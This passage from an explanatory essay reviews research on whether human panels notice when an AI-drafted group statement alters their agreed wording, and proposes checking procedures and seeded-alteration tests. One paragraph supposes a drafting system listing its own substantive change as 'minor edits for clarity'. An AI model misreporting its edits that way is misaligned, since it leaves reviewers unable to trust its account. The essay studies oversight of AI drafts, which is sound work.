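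A panel can still be better at noticing altered wording together than its members would be alone. One may remember the word "first", and another may remember why the panel insisted on it. Once one member says "we agreed that the buses come first", the others can check the claim against the draft and their own memories. The remark may also make the altered wording easier to spot, as a well-chosen question did in the experiments on semantic illusions. In a secret ballot without discussion, a member who notices the change can't tell the others.

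A dissenter in Asch's experiments could not correct the majority, because Asch had told them to keep giving the wrong answer. Real panel members can change their minds when someone points out a mistake. Whether anyone points one out depends partly on how the convener runs the approval.

| Condition | Favours catching a change | Favours silence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of speaking | Members record their own judgement first | Members speak after several others have approved | Strong for lines, untested for group statements |
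| Secrecy | Members object in private | Members approve by a show of hands | Written answers reduced errors with lines, but button presses helped less |
| Status | Nobody depends on another member's goodwill | Senior members control rewards | Weak, because every group of seniors and a junior also had a three-to-one majority |
| Effect of an objection | One objection reopens the text | Most members must object | No direct test |

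The evidence on order comes mainly from Deutsch and Gerard. When participants wrote down their own judgement before hearing the others, on a sheet they didn't have to sign or hand in, errors in the face-to-face groups fell from 7.08 to 1.67. But writing first helps only if a member has already noticed a problem. Someone who has overlooked a missing condition will record that the draft is fine, and may then be slower to accept a colleague's objection.

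The case for letting one objection reopen the text rests on reasoning. If the convener requires seven objections, each of the seven doubtful members has to believe that six others share her doubt, and pluralistic ignorance leads her to believe they don't. If one objection is enough, she doesn't need to guess what the others think. She may still hesitate to keep everyone late, so the rule is likely to work better if she can object privately. For the others to learn from a private objection, the convener would have to bring it to the whole panel and make clear that it came from a member.

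## Procedures that make people check a text before approving it

A convener can try to get more people to read the text, notice what is wrong with it, or object. The usual safeguard, a general warning to be careful, has mostly failed. Showing people the specific change, or having them recall what they wanted before they see the text, looks more promising. However, researchers have tested these methods on faces, emails and software requirements, not on group statements.

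### Reading: shorter texts, questions and restating

Shortening the text is the easiest remedy, but a shorter consent form did not reliably get more people to read it. A drafter who has to cut ten words may also remove a condition or a minority view.

Comprehension questions have better support. Rowbotham and colleagues compared their paper consent form with a tablet version that included a video and a quiz. Patients who used the tablet answered 75% of the questions correctly the next day, compared with 58% for paper. The tablet version also had more material and took an average of 9.5 minutes longer, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the quiz. A quiz also achieves little if wrong answers have no consequences, since parents who did badly on the questions about the children's app consented as readily as those who did well.

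The best question for a panel is one with different correct answers under the agreed text and the altered text. For the congestion charge, it could be "According to this statement, can the city start charging before the buses improve?" If the draft says "together with better bus services", the answer is yes. A member who answers no has read her own condition into the text. The panel should write such questions before it sees the draft, because a convener who hasn't noticed the change won't think to ask about it.

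The convener can ask members to restate the draft in their own words without anyone knowing where the fault might be. But people tend to correct an odd sentence without realising when they paraphrase it, so a member may write that the buses come first when the draft no longer says so. Somebody then has to compare her version with the draft. The convener should also ask her what the text says, not why she agrees with it, because arguing for a faulty text may make her agree with it more.

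### Noticing: recalling the choice first

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the Lund group's card trick with 30 students. After most swaps, the experimenter showed the student the wrong photograph and asked why she had chosen it, as in the original experiment. After one swap per student, he instead laid the photograph face down and began a guided interview.

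The interviewer asked the student to return in her mind to the moment of choice, hear his question again and picture the two faces. He then asked how she had chosen, for example what she had looked at first and what happened next. He never asked why, because asking why can lead people to invent justifications. She turned the photograph over only at the end, 17 to 45 minutes later.

Students detected 80% of the swaps that followed an interview (20 of 25) and 33% of the others (16 of 48), including swaps they identified only when questioned afterwards. They objected on the spot to 32% and 10% respectively, and these rates matter more for sign-off.

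Petitmengin and colleagues argue that the ordinary question leads people to comment on the picture in front of them without consulting their memory. Students did better after half an hour of interview than after a few seconds without one, so the memory had not faded. The interviewer knew which photographs were wrong because he also performed the card trick. The researchers checked that he never mentioned features of the faces, but his manner could still have suggested that there was something to find. The difference in immediate objections is also based on only 13 objections.

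Giving 12 panel members half an hour each would take six hours. A convener could more easily ask everyone to spend two minutes writing down what the panel agreed and how it got there, before anyone sees the draft. Nobody knows how much of the effect would remain with such a short exercise. The order probably matters, because a member who writes her summary with the draft in front of her can copy it.

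### Noticing: general warnings and specific instructions

In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018) tested warnings on 119 students who acted as eyewitnesses. The students watched four films of minor crimes and tried to pick each culprit from a line-up. Two days later, they explained their decisions as if to a judge, but for two of the films the researchers showed them a face they had not picked.

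One group of students first read the warning "Keep in mind that procedural errors can occur in eyewitness identification procedures!" Two other groups received a warning only after they had explained their decisions, and a fourth received none. The advance warning made no difference to how many students had reported a swap by the end, counting those who did so only in a questionnaire that revealed that swaps were possible. The published odds imply detection rates of about 61% with the advance warning and 65% with no warning.

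The results for immediate objections are more encouraging than that conclusion suggests. The same odds imply that students warned in advance objected to about 31% of the swaps on the spot, compared with 19% in the unwarned group and 14% in each of the two groups warned later. The researchers found a significant difference only from the groups warned later. But none of the three comparison groups had seen a warning at that point, and together they objected to about 15% of the swaps. A convener usually can't question people twice, so earlier objections would be useful even if the total stayed the same.

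General warnings about AI have been less effective. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) had 186 medical students diagnose ambiguous cases, then showed them a contrary opinion attributed to ChatGPT. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when a prominent warning accompanied the opinion and 15.3% when it did not. Because they ignored most of the advice even without the warning, it had little room to reduce their reliance on it. Warnings also failed in the experiments on AI-written paragraphs and autocomplete, where people did follow the AI.

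Training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Telling people exactly what to look for works better than a general warning. In the Lund group's online face experiment, people told to catch swaps missed fewer than half as many as the others did. An instruction such as "Check whether the draft still says that the buses must improve first" gives a panel member a task she can finish in a few seconds, while "AI can make mistakes" doesn't tell her what to check. To write such an instruction, someone has to know which points are at risk.

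### Noticing: marked changes and side-by-side texts

Marking the changes removes the need to guess. In word-processing software, the altered sentence would look like this:

Most of us support a congestion charge, ~~but only if bus services improve first~~ **together with better bus services**.

When deleted words stay on the page with a line through them, a reader does not have to remember that the original included the word "first". The reader can also see what was left out, which even careful reading of the final text alone cannot reveal.

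*Beyond the Chat* (2023) tested InkSync, an editor that shows an AI's suggestions as marked changes within the user's document. In one study, 35 people personalised emails for a travel agency, while the AI had hidden instructions to make about half of its suggestions subtly false. In one task, users saw only the marked changes and rejected 23.4% of the false ones. In another, the editor also attached a warning to each change that added new information and offered search queries for checking that information, and users rejected 43.5% of the false changes.

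The study lists the task without warnings first, so practice or growing suspicion may explain part of the improvement. Even with help, people accepted more than half of the false changes. With marking alone, they accepted about three-quarters, but the errors concerned places such as Madagascar that they knew little about. Marking shows readers what changed, but they still have to judge whether the change is right. A panel member judging a change to her own condition has the knowledge that InkSync's users lacked.

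Marking changes only works when the new version is an edit of an earlier text. InkSync's designers told the AI to make small edits and avoid rewriting whole paragraphs. If a drafting system writes a new statement from 12 separate opinions, nearly every word is new, so marking the changes is useless.

The convener could then show each member her own words beside the draft. Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, studied this arrangement with 26 software students and professionals. Each wrote five requirements for a new programming tool, and GPT-4o rewrote them. Participants compared the two versions and mostly preferred the rewritten ones, including on how well they matched what the writer had meant. They reported factual or logical errors in seven of the 130 revisions. Experienced users reported six of these among their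 50 revisions, and the other participants reported one among their 80.

The researchers planted no errors, so nobody knows how many errors participants missed. More worryingly, in 43% of the comparisons, participants said the revision had added something important that they had not stated. The model may have guessed well, or participants may have accepted plausible additions as their own thoughts. A panel member could react the same way to a draft that adds "so that children can breathe cleaner air".

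Offering two complete versions to choose between is an even weaker check, because people can pick the one they like better without finding the difference. *What's the Difference?* (2025) asked participants to compare two sets of ten short AI-written texts that differed systematically in one respect. Fewer than 60% found a difference in gender, and 25% found one in the crops the texts mentioned. More participants found the difference when software pointed out the word patterns that distinguished the two sets.

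### Noticing: interfaces that expose what an AI left out

Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024), in *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, argue that people can recover from an AI's bad choices only if they can notice them and have enough context to judge them. In one of their examples, a search for how the chance of having twins changes with a mother's age led Google's AI to give surprisingly high rates of 5% to 7% for women over 35. The source page showed that these figures applied only to fertility treatment, and that the rate for younger women was even higher. The numbers were correct, but a reader without that context would assume that younger women had fewer twins.

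As a remedy, they recommend keeping the source text visible. Their example is an existing reading tool that prints the less important words of a document more faintly but leaves every word legible. A version for a panel could show all 12 written opinions and fade whatever the draft did not use. An opponent of the charge would see her unused sentence about night-shift workers in pale grey. This version is an extrapolation, and it would become unwieldy with a thousand contributors.

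### Noticing: difficult type and prompts to think

Some remedies try to slow readers down without showing them anything new. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed the question about Moses and the Ark in either plain black type or a grey, script-like font that was harder to read. Of the students who read the plain version, 88% missed that the Ark was Noah's and answered "two", compared with 53% of those who read the difficult one. In a second experiment, which asked what had swallowed Joshua when the story is about Jonah, the difficult font reduced wrong answers from 47% to 23%.

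The difficult font also made people worse at a question that contained no error. In the first experiment, the share who correctly named Switzerland as the country famous for cuckoo clocks and pocket knives fell from 88% to 53%. Nobody called the question faulty, but more people named another country or said they didn't know. The font seems to have made readers doubt their first answer whether or not it was right. That experiment had only 32 participants, and later evidence contradicts a related claim, that difficult fonts help people solve reasoning puzzles. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined the well-known experiment behind that claim with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit. They did not test the Moses question. Still, a convener has little reason to make a statement hard to read, especially if some members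 have poor eyesight.

Researchers now study prompts that require people to think before they accept an AI's output. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most such methods target decisions with a right answer. Fewer address writing, but in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as reorganising a city council's minutes. An AI supplied a plan and a draft for each task, and three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft.

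Before giving their final assessment, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

Ghosh and colleagues recommend the question about assumptions, because people who answered it accepted faulty drafts least often. But the difference was significant only against the what-if question, not against the "Proceed" button. After adjustment for the tasks and for differences between participants, the odds of accurate feedback were actually 55% lower with the question about assumptions than with no question. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, although people who answered it accepted the most faulty drafts, so a panel's liking for a check isn't a good reason for a convener to choose it.

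The what-if question resembles considering the opposite, in which people look for reasons why their first judgement could be wrong. The question's poor result doesn't rule the technique out, because it asked about the AI's procedure and not what the user wanted. A better version for the panel, though untested, might be "Name something the city could do under this wording that we would reject." For the altered draft, one answer is that the city could start charging in March and improve the buses later.

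*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) observed what careful users do unprompted. It gave people an AI that supplied planted misinformation. Those who accepted little of it tended to read the task closely at the start and to work more independently after checking the AI's answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which summarises the logs of its 77 participants, reports that heavy users of the misinformation often copied whole paragraphs, and that some accepted false claims despite hesitating. Close reading and independent work may simply be habits of careful people, so imposing them on others might not help.

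### Objecting: buttons, doubts and requests for a fault

None of these methods helps if a member notices the change and says nothing, as many participants did in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. A visible way to object is a first step, but it is not enough. In the first experiment by Marchant and colleagues, students had a button for reporting swaps but used it for only about one swap in five. Every group had the button, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

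In the online version, the button read "I actually prefer the other face", which lets people object without accusing anyone of a mistake. A panel might offer its members a similar option, such as "I would put this differently". The drawback of this gentler wording is that the convener would have to ask whether the draft is inaccurate or the member has changed her mind.

A convener could also ask members how confident they are that the draft is right. In a study by Sagana and colleagues, student eyewitnesses rated their confidence before and after explaining each decision. It fell from 69% to 44% when the researchers had swapped the face, and from 71% to 66% when they had not. The students objected to only 19% of the swaps at the time. Even if confidence had dropped to zero in those cases, they would account for only about 13 points of the 25-point fall. The rest must have come from students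 who felt less sure but did not object. "Not sure" is therefore a useful answer to offer beside "approve" and "object".

Private answers make it easier to object by reducing the pressure to conform. Requiring every member to name at least one fault makes it easier still, because each member knows the others must criticize the draft too. But it also produces complaints about faithful drafts. If a statement has five phrases and 12 members each name one, at least three must name the same phrase, even if they choose at random. Six or more would name the same phrase by chance about 10% of the time. Agreement among a few members is therefore weak evidence of a fault, so a real objection shared by only the three opponents would be hard to distinguish from chance. Asking everyone which phrase is least accurate, and then whether it needs to change, would separate real objections from answers members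 gave only because they had to.

### False alarms, fatigue and the convener's own tools

Every extra check gives members another chance to object to a faithful text. If checking doubled each member's false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%, a panel of 12 would raise at least one false alarm on 72% of faithful statements, up from 46%. That rate is tolerable if each objection leads to two minutes of discussion, but not if each one sends the statement back to the drafting system.

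People also lose patience with checking. InkSync's users spent an average of 44 seconds verifying a change. At that rate, a report with 100 changes would take 73 minutes, and a member who has an "Accept all" button may well press it after the first ten. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that explanations of AI output protect people from overreliance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. For a long report, the panel could check changes to conditions, quantities and the groups mentioned, and skip changes to punctuation.

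There is a subtler risk if the convener who commissioned the draft also supplies the comparison. The drafting system might list its own changes and describe the new wording about buses as "minor edits for clarity", and a member who relied on that list would be trusting the same system twice. Glassman and colleagues similarly argue that a second AI may help people catch more of the first one's mistakes, but that its choices need checking too. Ordinary comparison software is safer because it matches the words mechanically and anyone can run it again. The panel should also keep its own copy of the agreed sentence, since a comparison with the wrong original will show no change.

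### A procedure for the congestion-charge panel

The procedure below combines the more promising methods. No experiment has tested any of its steps on a group approving a shared statement, so "direct" means only that researchers have tested the method itself on other material.

| Step | What the panel does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | The panel writes down its agreed sentence. Each member privately notes her conditions and reasons. | Extrapolated from the guided interviews by Petitmengin and colleagues |
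| 2. Question | Before seeing the draft, members write two or three questions about points that matter, such as whether charging can start before the buses improve. They then answer them from the draft alone. | Extrapolated from quizzes on consent forms |
| 3. Compare | A member chosen by the panel displays the agreed sentence with every change marked. | Partly direct: warnings and search help increased rejections in *Beyond the Chat*, but the study did not compare marked with unmarked changes |
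| 4. Instruct | The convener asks members to look for a changed condition, a missing group or a different meaning of "we". | Direct for swapped faces, where participants knew what kind of change to expect |
| 5. Answer | Each member privately writes "approve", "object" or "not sure", and names any phrase she doubts. | Direct for writing a judgement before hearing others, with lines; extrapolated for "not sure" |
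| 6. Resolve | One objection or doubt brings the phrase before the whole panel, which checks it against the record from step 1. | Extrapolated |
| 7. Repeat | After any revision, the panel compares the whole text again, including sentences it has already approved. | Extrapolated |

Suppose the draft contains both subtle changes, "together with better bus services" and "We" for "Most of us". At step 2, some supporters answer that charging can't start before the buses improve, because they assume the draft still contains their condition. The marked text at step 3 shows them that it doesn't. It also shows all 12 members that "Most of us" has gone, which only the three opponents were likely to notice before. If each member who can see a problem has a 20% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection rises from 49% to 93%. The gain is probably smaller, because supporters may be less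 willing to object on the opponents' behalf.

For a single sentence, the procedure might take 15 minutes. A panel with only five minutes should keep the agreed sentence, the marked comparison and the private answers. The comparison lets members see a missing condition even if they don't remember it, and the private answers let them report it without having to be the first to speak.

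## Testing sign-off with deliberately altered statements

A convener can test how well a panel checks its statements by altering one on purpose (a seeded alteration) and seeing whether anyone objects. No published experiment appears to have tried this on group statements drafted by AI. Tessler and colleagues argue that AI used in democratic processes will need continuing monitoring, with people ready to step in when it goes wrong. Seeded alterations would be one way to monitor it.

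### The closest existing tests

Wu's swapped AI answers come close to a test of sign-off, but each annotator was judging somebody else's text. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, professionals checked AI drafts that would go out under their own names. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 draft replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. Only one of the 20 sent no faulty replies, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

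In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues used a mock election to study in more detail where checking fails. At two public libraries in Michigan, 241 people voted on touch screens. The machines printed a paper ballot for each voter to carry to a scanner, with one of the 13 races wrong on every ballot. An observer noted who looked at the paper for at least two seconds. Staff recorded complaints, and voters reported in an exit survey whether anything about the ballot had seemed odd.

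| What voters received | Looked at the ballot | Told staff | Identified the error in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 40% | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| A sign above the scanner | 13% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| A question at the scanner: had they carefully reviewed each selection? | 39% | 12.9% | 19.4% |
| The same question, plus a written list of candidates to vote for | 95% | 86% | 71% |

Without a prompt, nearly as many voters complained as identified the error in the survey, so the poor result owes little to voters who noticed the error but kept quiet. Most had not looked. The written list made the biggest difference, which is encouraging for a panel that keeps a copy of its agreed sentence. But only 21 people were in that group, the researchers had made up the list at random, and voters may have checked their ballots mainly to see whether they had followed instructions.

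In the last row, more people complained to staff than identified the error when surveyed. The survey counted only those who correctly named the affected race, while a complaint could be vague. A test that compares private detection with public objection needs to apply the same standard to both and include some unaltered texts. Bernhard and colleagues altered every ballot, so they could not measure how often voters would have complained about a correct one.

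### A design for the congestion-charge panel

To run such a test, the convener starts with a text the panel has already agreed is faithful. Someone outside the panel writes altered versions, each with a single change. Varying the size of the change shows roughly how large it must be before members notice it.

| Wording about the buses | What the city could do |
|---|---|
| "but only if bus services improve first" (faithful) | Charge drivers after the buses have improved |
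| "but only once bus improvements are under way" | Charge drivers as soon as work starts on a bus lane |
| "together with better bus services" | Charge drivers now and promise the buses for later |
| No mention of buses | Charge drivers and leave the buses as they are |

Other versions would replace "Most of us" with "We" or reverse the panel's position, so that the test also covers different kinds of change. A computer assigns one version to each panel at random. The staff running the session should not know which version they are presenting, because their manner could give it away.

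Members first read the text alone and privately record their verdict and any phrase they doubt. The panel then discusses the statement and approves or rejects it in its usual way. Before revealing whether the text was altered, the convener asks each member whether it differed from what the panel agreed. Comparing these answers with the discussion shows who noticed a change and kept quiet. Because writing down a judgement first can reduce conformity, half of the panels should start with the discussion instead.

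Counting false alarms shows how many objections the alteration really caused. Suppose 30% of members object to an altered text and 12% object to the faithful one. Some of the 30% would have objected anyway. If *C* is the rate for the altered text, *F* the rate for the faithful one and *d* the share who respond to the change itself, then

*d* = (*C* − *F*) ÷ (1 − *F*) = (0.30 − 0.12) ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.20

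The convener can check this figure by counting only the objections that name the altered phrase.

Researchers need large samples to detect objections to subtle changes. To have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a 9% objection rate from a 5% false-alarm rate, they need roughly 630 people for each version. If 30% object to the altered text, about 35 people per version are enough.

Watching for an unusual number of complaints cannot replace an experiment. *They may look and look, yet not see* (2019) calculates how many voters it would take to detect faulty voting machines this way. Suppose voters normally ask to redo 0.5% of ballots, and 7% of those with an altered ballot notice and ask for a new one. To detect enough altered votes to overturn a 5% margin, with false alarms and missed problems each limited to 5%, officials would need 19,573 voters. They would also have to know the normal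 rate of requests, which changes from one election to the next. A convener has the same difficulty, since some topics draw more objections than others and opponents of a statement can encourage people to complain.

### From one member's catch rate to the panel's

At Wu's 9% rate, a panel of 12 whose members act independently has a 68% chance (1 − 0.91¹²) of raising at least one objection. The expected number of objections is about one (12 × 0.09), and the panel would raise exactly one 38% of the time and three or more only 9% of the time. If one objection is enough to reject a statement, the panel would therefore catch about two-thirds of the alterations. If a majority vote decides, at least seven members have to object, which would happen about once in 40,000 altered statements. A published catch rate therefore means little unless the convener also states the decision rule.

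The 68% also depends on members missing different alterations. If everybody misses some of the same ones, the panel catches fewer than its members' average suggests. In each row below, a member objects to 9% of alterations overall.

| How the 9% comes about | Chance of at least one objection |
|---|---|
| Each member has a 9% chance of objecting to every alteration | 68% |
| 18% for half of the alterations, none for the rest | 45% |
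| 30% for three in ten, none for the rest | 30% |
| 90% for one in ten, none for the rest | 10% |

Differences between people affect a panel's chance of objecting to an altered statement less than differences between texts do. In Wu's experiment, 39 of the 50 annotators objected to none of their four swaps, slightly more than the 34 expected if everyone had the same 9% chance of objecting each time, so a few annotators may have been more alert than the others. A randomly chosen panel will usually include some alert people, and its chance of raising an objection remains 68%. But even alert members may all miss a change as subtle as "together with better bus services".

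*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites visual search work by Wolfe and colleagues in which a second person tended to miss the same targets as the first. Discussion could also make panel members' errors more alike, since they have all heard the same arguments and may share the same loose memory of what they agreed. The convener therefore can't work out a panel's catch rate from tests on individuals and has to test whole panels.

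### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose 20 panels each receive an altered statement and all 20 catch it. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If panels miss a share *m* of such alterations, the chance that none of 20 gets through is (1 − *m*)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So a process with a perfect score might still let through about one alteration in seven.

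| Altered statements tested, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate | People needed in panels of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 240 |
| 59 | 5% | 708 |
| 299 | 1% | 3,588 |

These numbers exclude the panels that receive faithful texts. Showing 20 alterations to a single panel would cost less, but the results would not be independent, because everyone would be on guard after the first catch. Smaller groups would also cost less, since 59 tests with groups of five need only 295 people. However, if each member objects 9% of the time, a group of five raises an objection only 38% of the time, so its results would not apply to a panel of 12. The upper bound also covers only the kinds of alteration that the researchers tested, so catching 20 reversals would not show whether panels notice dropped conditions.

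### Estimating the errors that remain

A citizens' assembly approving a report of 10,000 words may want to know how many errors are left after its members have checked it. Software engineers estimate this by error seeding, a method that *Software Quality* traces to a 1972 report by Harlan Mills of IBM. One tester adds a known number of faults to a program, and the others look for as many faults as they can. If they find the same share of genuine faults as of seeded ones, then

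genuine faults in total = genuine faults found × seeded faults ÷ seeded faults found

Suppose the convener seeds 10 faults in the report, and members find four of them along with six genuine faults. If members find both kinds at the same rate, the estimated number of genuine faults is 6 × 10 ÷ 4, or 15, so nine remain. But finding four of 10 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, which would put the total number of genuine faults between 8 and 49. An assembly can therefore use 10 seeded faults to learn that its checking is poor, but not to determine how many genuine faults are left.

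The estimate also assumes that seeded and genuine faults are equally hard to find. If members find genuine faults half as easily as seeded ones, at a rate of 20%, the total is 30. If they find them twice as easily, the total is seven or eight.

Software research gives mixed support for this assumption. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment in which researchers seeded one error in each of 408 versions of 17 programs that all did the same job. Both the seeded and the genuine errors varied widely in how hard they were to find, so a few seeded errors chosen for convenience can easily be too hard or too easy. Andrews, a computer scientist, found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while faults generated by systematic rules resembled real ones.

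A convener can test the assumption that readers catch hand-made changes about as often as the drafting system's own errors. The system writes many statements from the same record, and independent checkers pick out those that misstate it. New readers then review these alongside drafts with hand-made changes. If readers catch 40% of one kind and 15% of the other, the hand-made changes are a poor substitute for genuine errors. The comparison can only include genuine errors that the checkers found.

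### False threats at airports and hidden cancers

For years, airport X-ray machines have sometimes added a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then shown the security officer whether they caught it. Under EU rules, many airports retrain officers who find too few of these planted threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), officers at the airport studied caught 88% of them.

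Some of these images were probably too easy. When 51 officers rated a sample of 600, they judged 34% to be unrealistic. They typically complained that no terrorist would hide the threat where it was, as with a gun on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well officers would find real threats. If officers caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones ((88 − 34) ÷ 66). The hit rate is still useful for comparing officers, since those who do better on false threats also do better in a certification test.

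A test can also mislead if its planted targets are too common. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Only about 1% of the mammograms read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of the same radiologists later read all 100 cases in one sitting, with cancer in half of them, they missed only 12% of the cancers. The two settings differed in other ways, but radiologists seem unlikely to try harder in a laboratory exercise with no patients at stake.

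The effect may be larger for even rarer targets. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). People who seldom see a target become less willing to report one and stop searching sooner (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). These changes usually reduce false alarms as well.

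Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is to fix. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) greatly reduced misses by letting people correct their answers. Chen and Howe note that this helps when people press the wrong button too quickly, but not when the search is difficult. A convener could still easily let members withdraw an approval the next day.

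If a drafting system is usually accurate, altered statements will be rare, and a panel that approves many drafts may become less likely to catch them. A test that alters half its statements would then overestimate how often the panel catches them in practice. Altering one in 50 would be more realistic, but the convener would need 1,000 statements to include 20 alterations. Giving each panel one statement avoids the problem, as long as members don't know how many panels receive an altered one. That design suits a panel that meets once, but it doesn't measure how carefully a standing panel reads its thirtieth draft.

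### Consent and deception

Showing people a false account of their own views deceives them, even if only for an hour. The usual safeguard is to ask for their consent in advance without saying when the test will happen. The 14 radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues all agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case during their normal work. Panel members could likewise be told in their invitation that they may at some point see a draft with a deliberate error, which the convener will reveal the same day.

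Such a notice may change the result. Chen and Howe told volunteers that many extra images containing a target had been added to keep targets common. In the more realistic of their two experiments, the volunteers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were not clearly better at telling images with a target from those without one. A catch rate measured after a notice therefore applies only to panels that receive the same notice. The simplest solution is to give the notice to every panel, including those the convener does not plan to test.

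Wu asked annotators for general consent, told them about the swaps afterwards and let them withdraw their data, which nobody did. But those annotators were paid to evaluate chatbot answers, and residents who have spent an evening on a local dispute may feel more strongly about being misled.

### Opinions, published texts and trust

People who accept an altered answer may still lean towards it a week later, so the convener should reveal the change before the session ends and show members the agreed sentence beside the altered one. Nobody should have to argue for the altered text before then. Revealing the change may not fully undo its effect. To check whether any shift remains, the convener can ask members for their opinions again a week later and compare their answers with those of members who saw the unaltered text. When the real decision is close or bitterly disputed, it is safer to test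 a separate panel whose statement nobody will use.

The altered text might also be published by mistake. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* quotes a standard warning to software engineers that inserting faults "involves the obvious risk of leaving them there". Evans and colleagues blocked their planted cases from official reports, and told radiologists who tried to file an abnormal result that the case was a test. For a panel, someone independent of the convener should keep the faithful text and a list of every change. After the reveal, members should be asked to approve the restored text, because they previously approved a different version. Before publication, the independent person should use ordinary comparison software to check that no alterations remain.

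Members who learn that the convener showed them a false statement may start to doubt the genuine ones. A little doubt may prompt more objections, but members who lose all trust may refuse to sign anything. The convener can reduce this risk by agreeing the test with members' representatives beforehand and publishing the results, including the failures. It should not publish individual scores. An airport can send an officer for retraining, but panel members are there to give their views, and a missed alteration is a fault in the procedure. The convener may need to tell members this, because some voters in the mock election who noticed a wrong ballot thought they might have made the mistake themselves.

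### Who chooses the alterations

A convener that wants to pass the test can improve its score without falsifying any results by choosing alterations that are easy to catch. Suppose panels catch 95% of reversals and 30% of dropped conditions. In a test with 16 reversals and four dropped conditions, they would be expected to catch 82% of the alterations. With four reversals and 16 dropped conditions, the same panels would be expected to catch 43%.

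An independent body should therefore design the test. It could publish a list of the kinds of alteration in advance, choose among them at random and seal its choices before the first session. It should also report the catch rate for each kind separately, alongside the false-alarm rate. People who disagree with the likely majority should help write the list. The three opponents of the congestion charge, for example, would readily suggest replacing "Most of us" with "We".

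The timing should also be unpredictable. *They may look and look, yet not see* warns that if officials test voting machines on a schedule, an attacker can make the machines behave properly during the tests. A convener that knows which sessions are tests could likewise allow an extra half hour for reading or remind everyone to check the conditions.

An attacker could also alter votes only for people who are unlikely to notice, such as voters who use the audio interface or read the ballot in a second language. Panel members in the same position may be the least able to spot that their view has been removed from a group statement. If there are enough of them, the test should separately measure how often they catch alterations that remove their own views, because a good average for the whole panel could hide a poor result for them.
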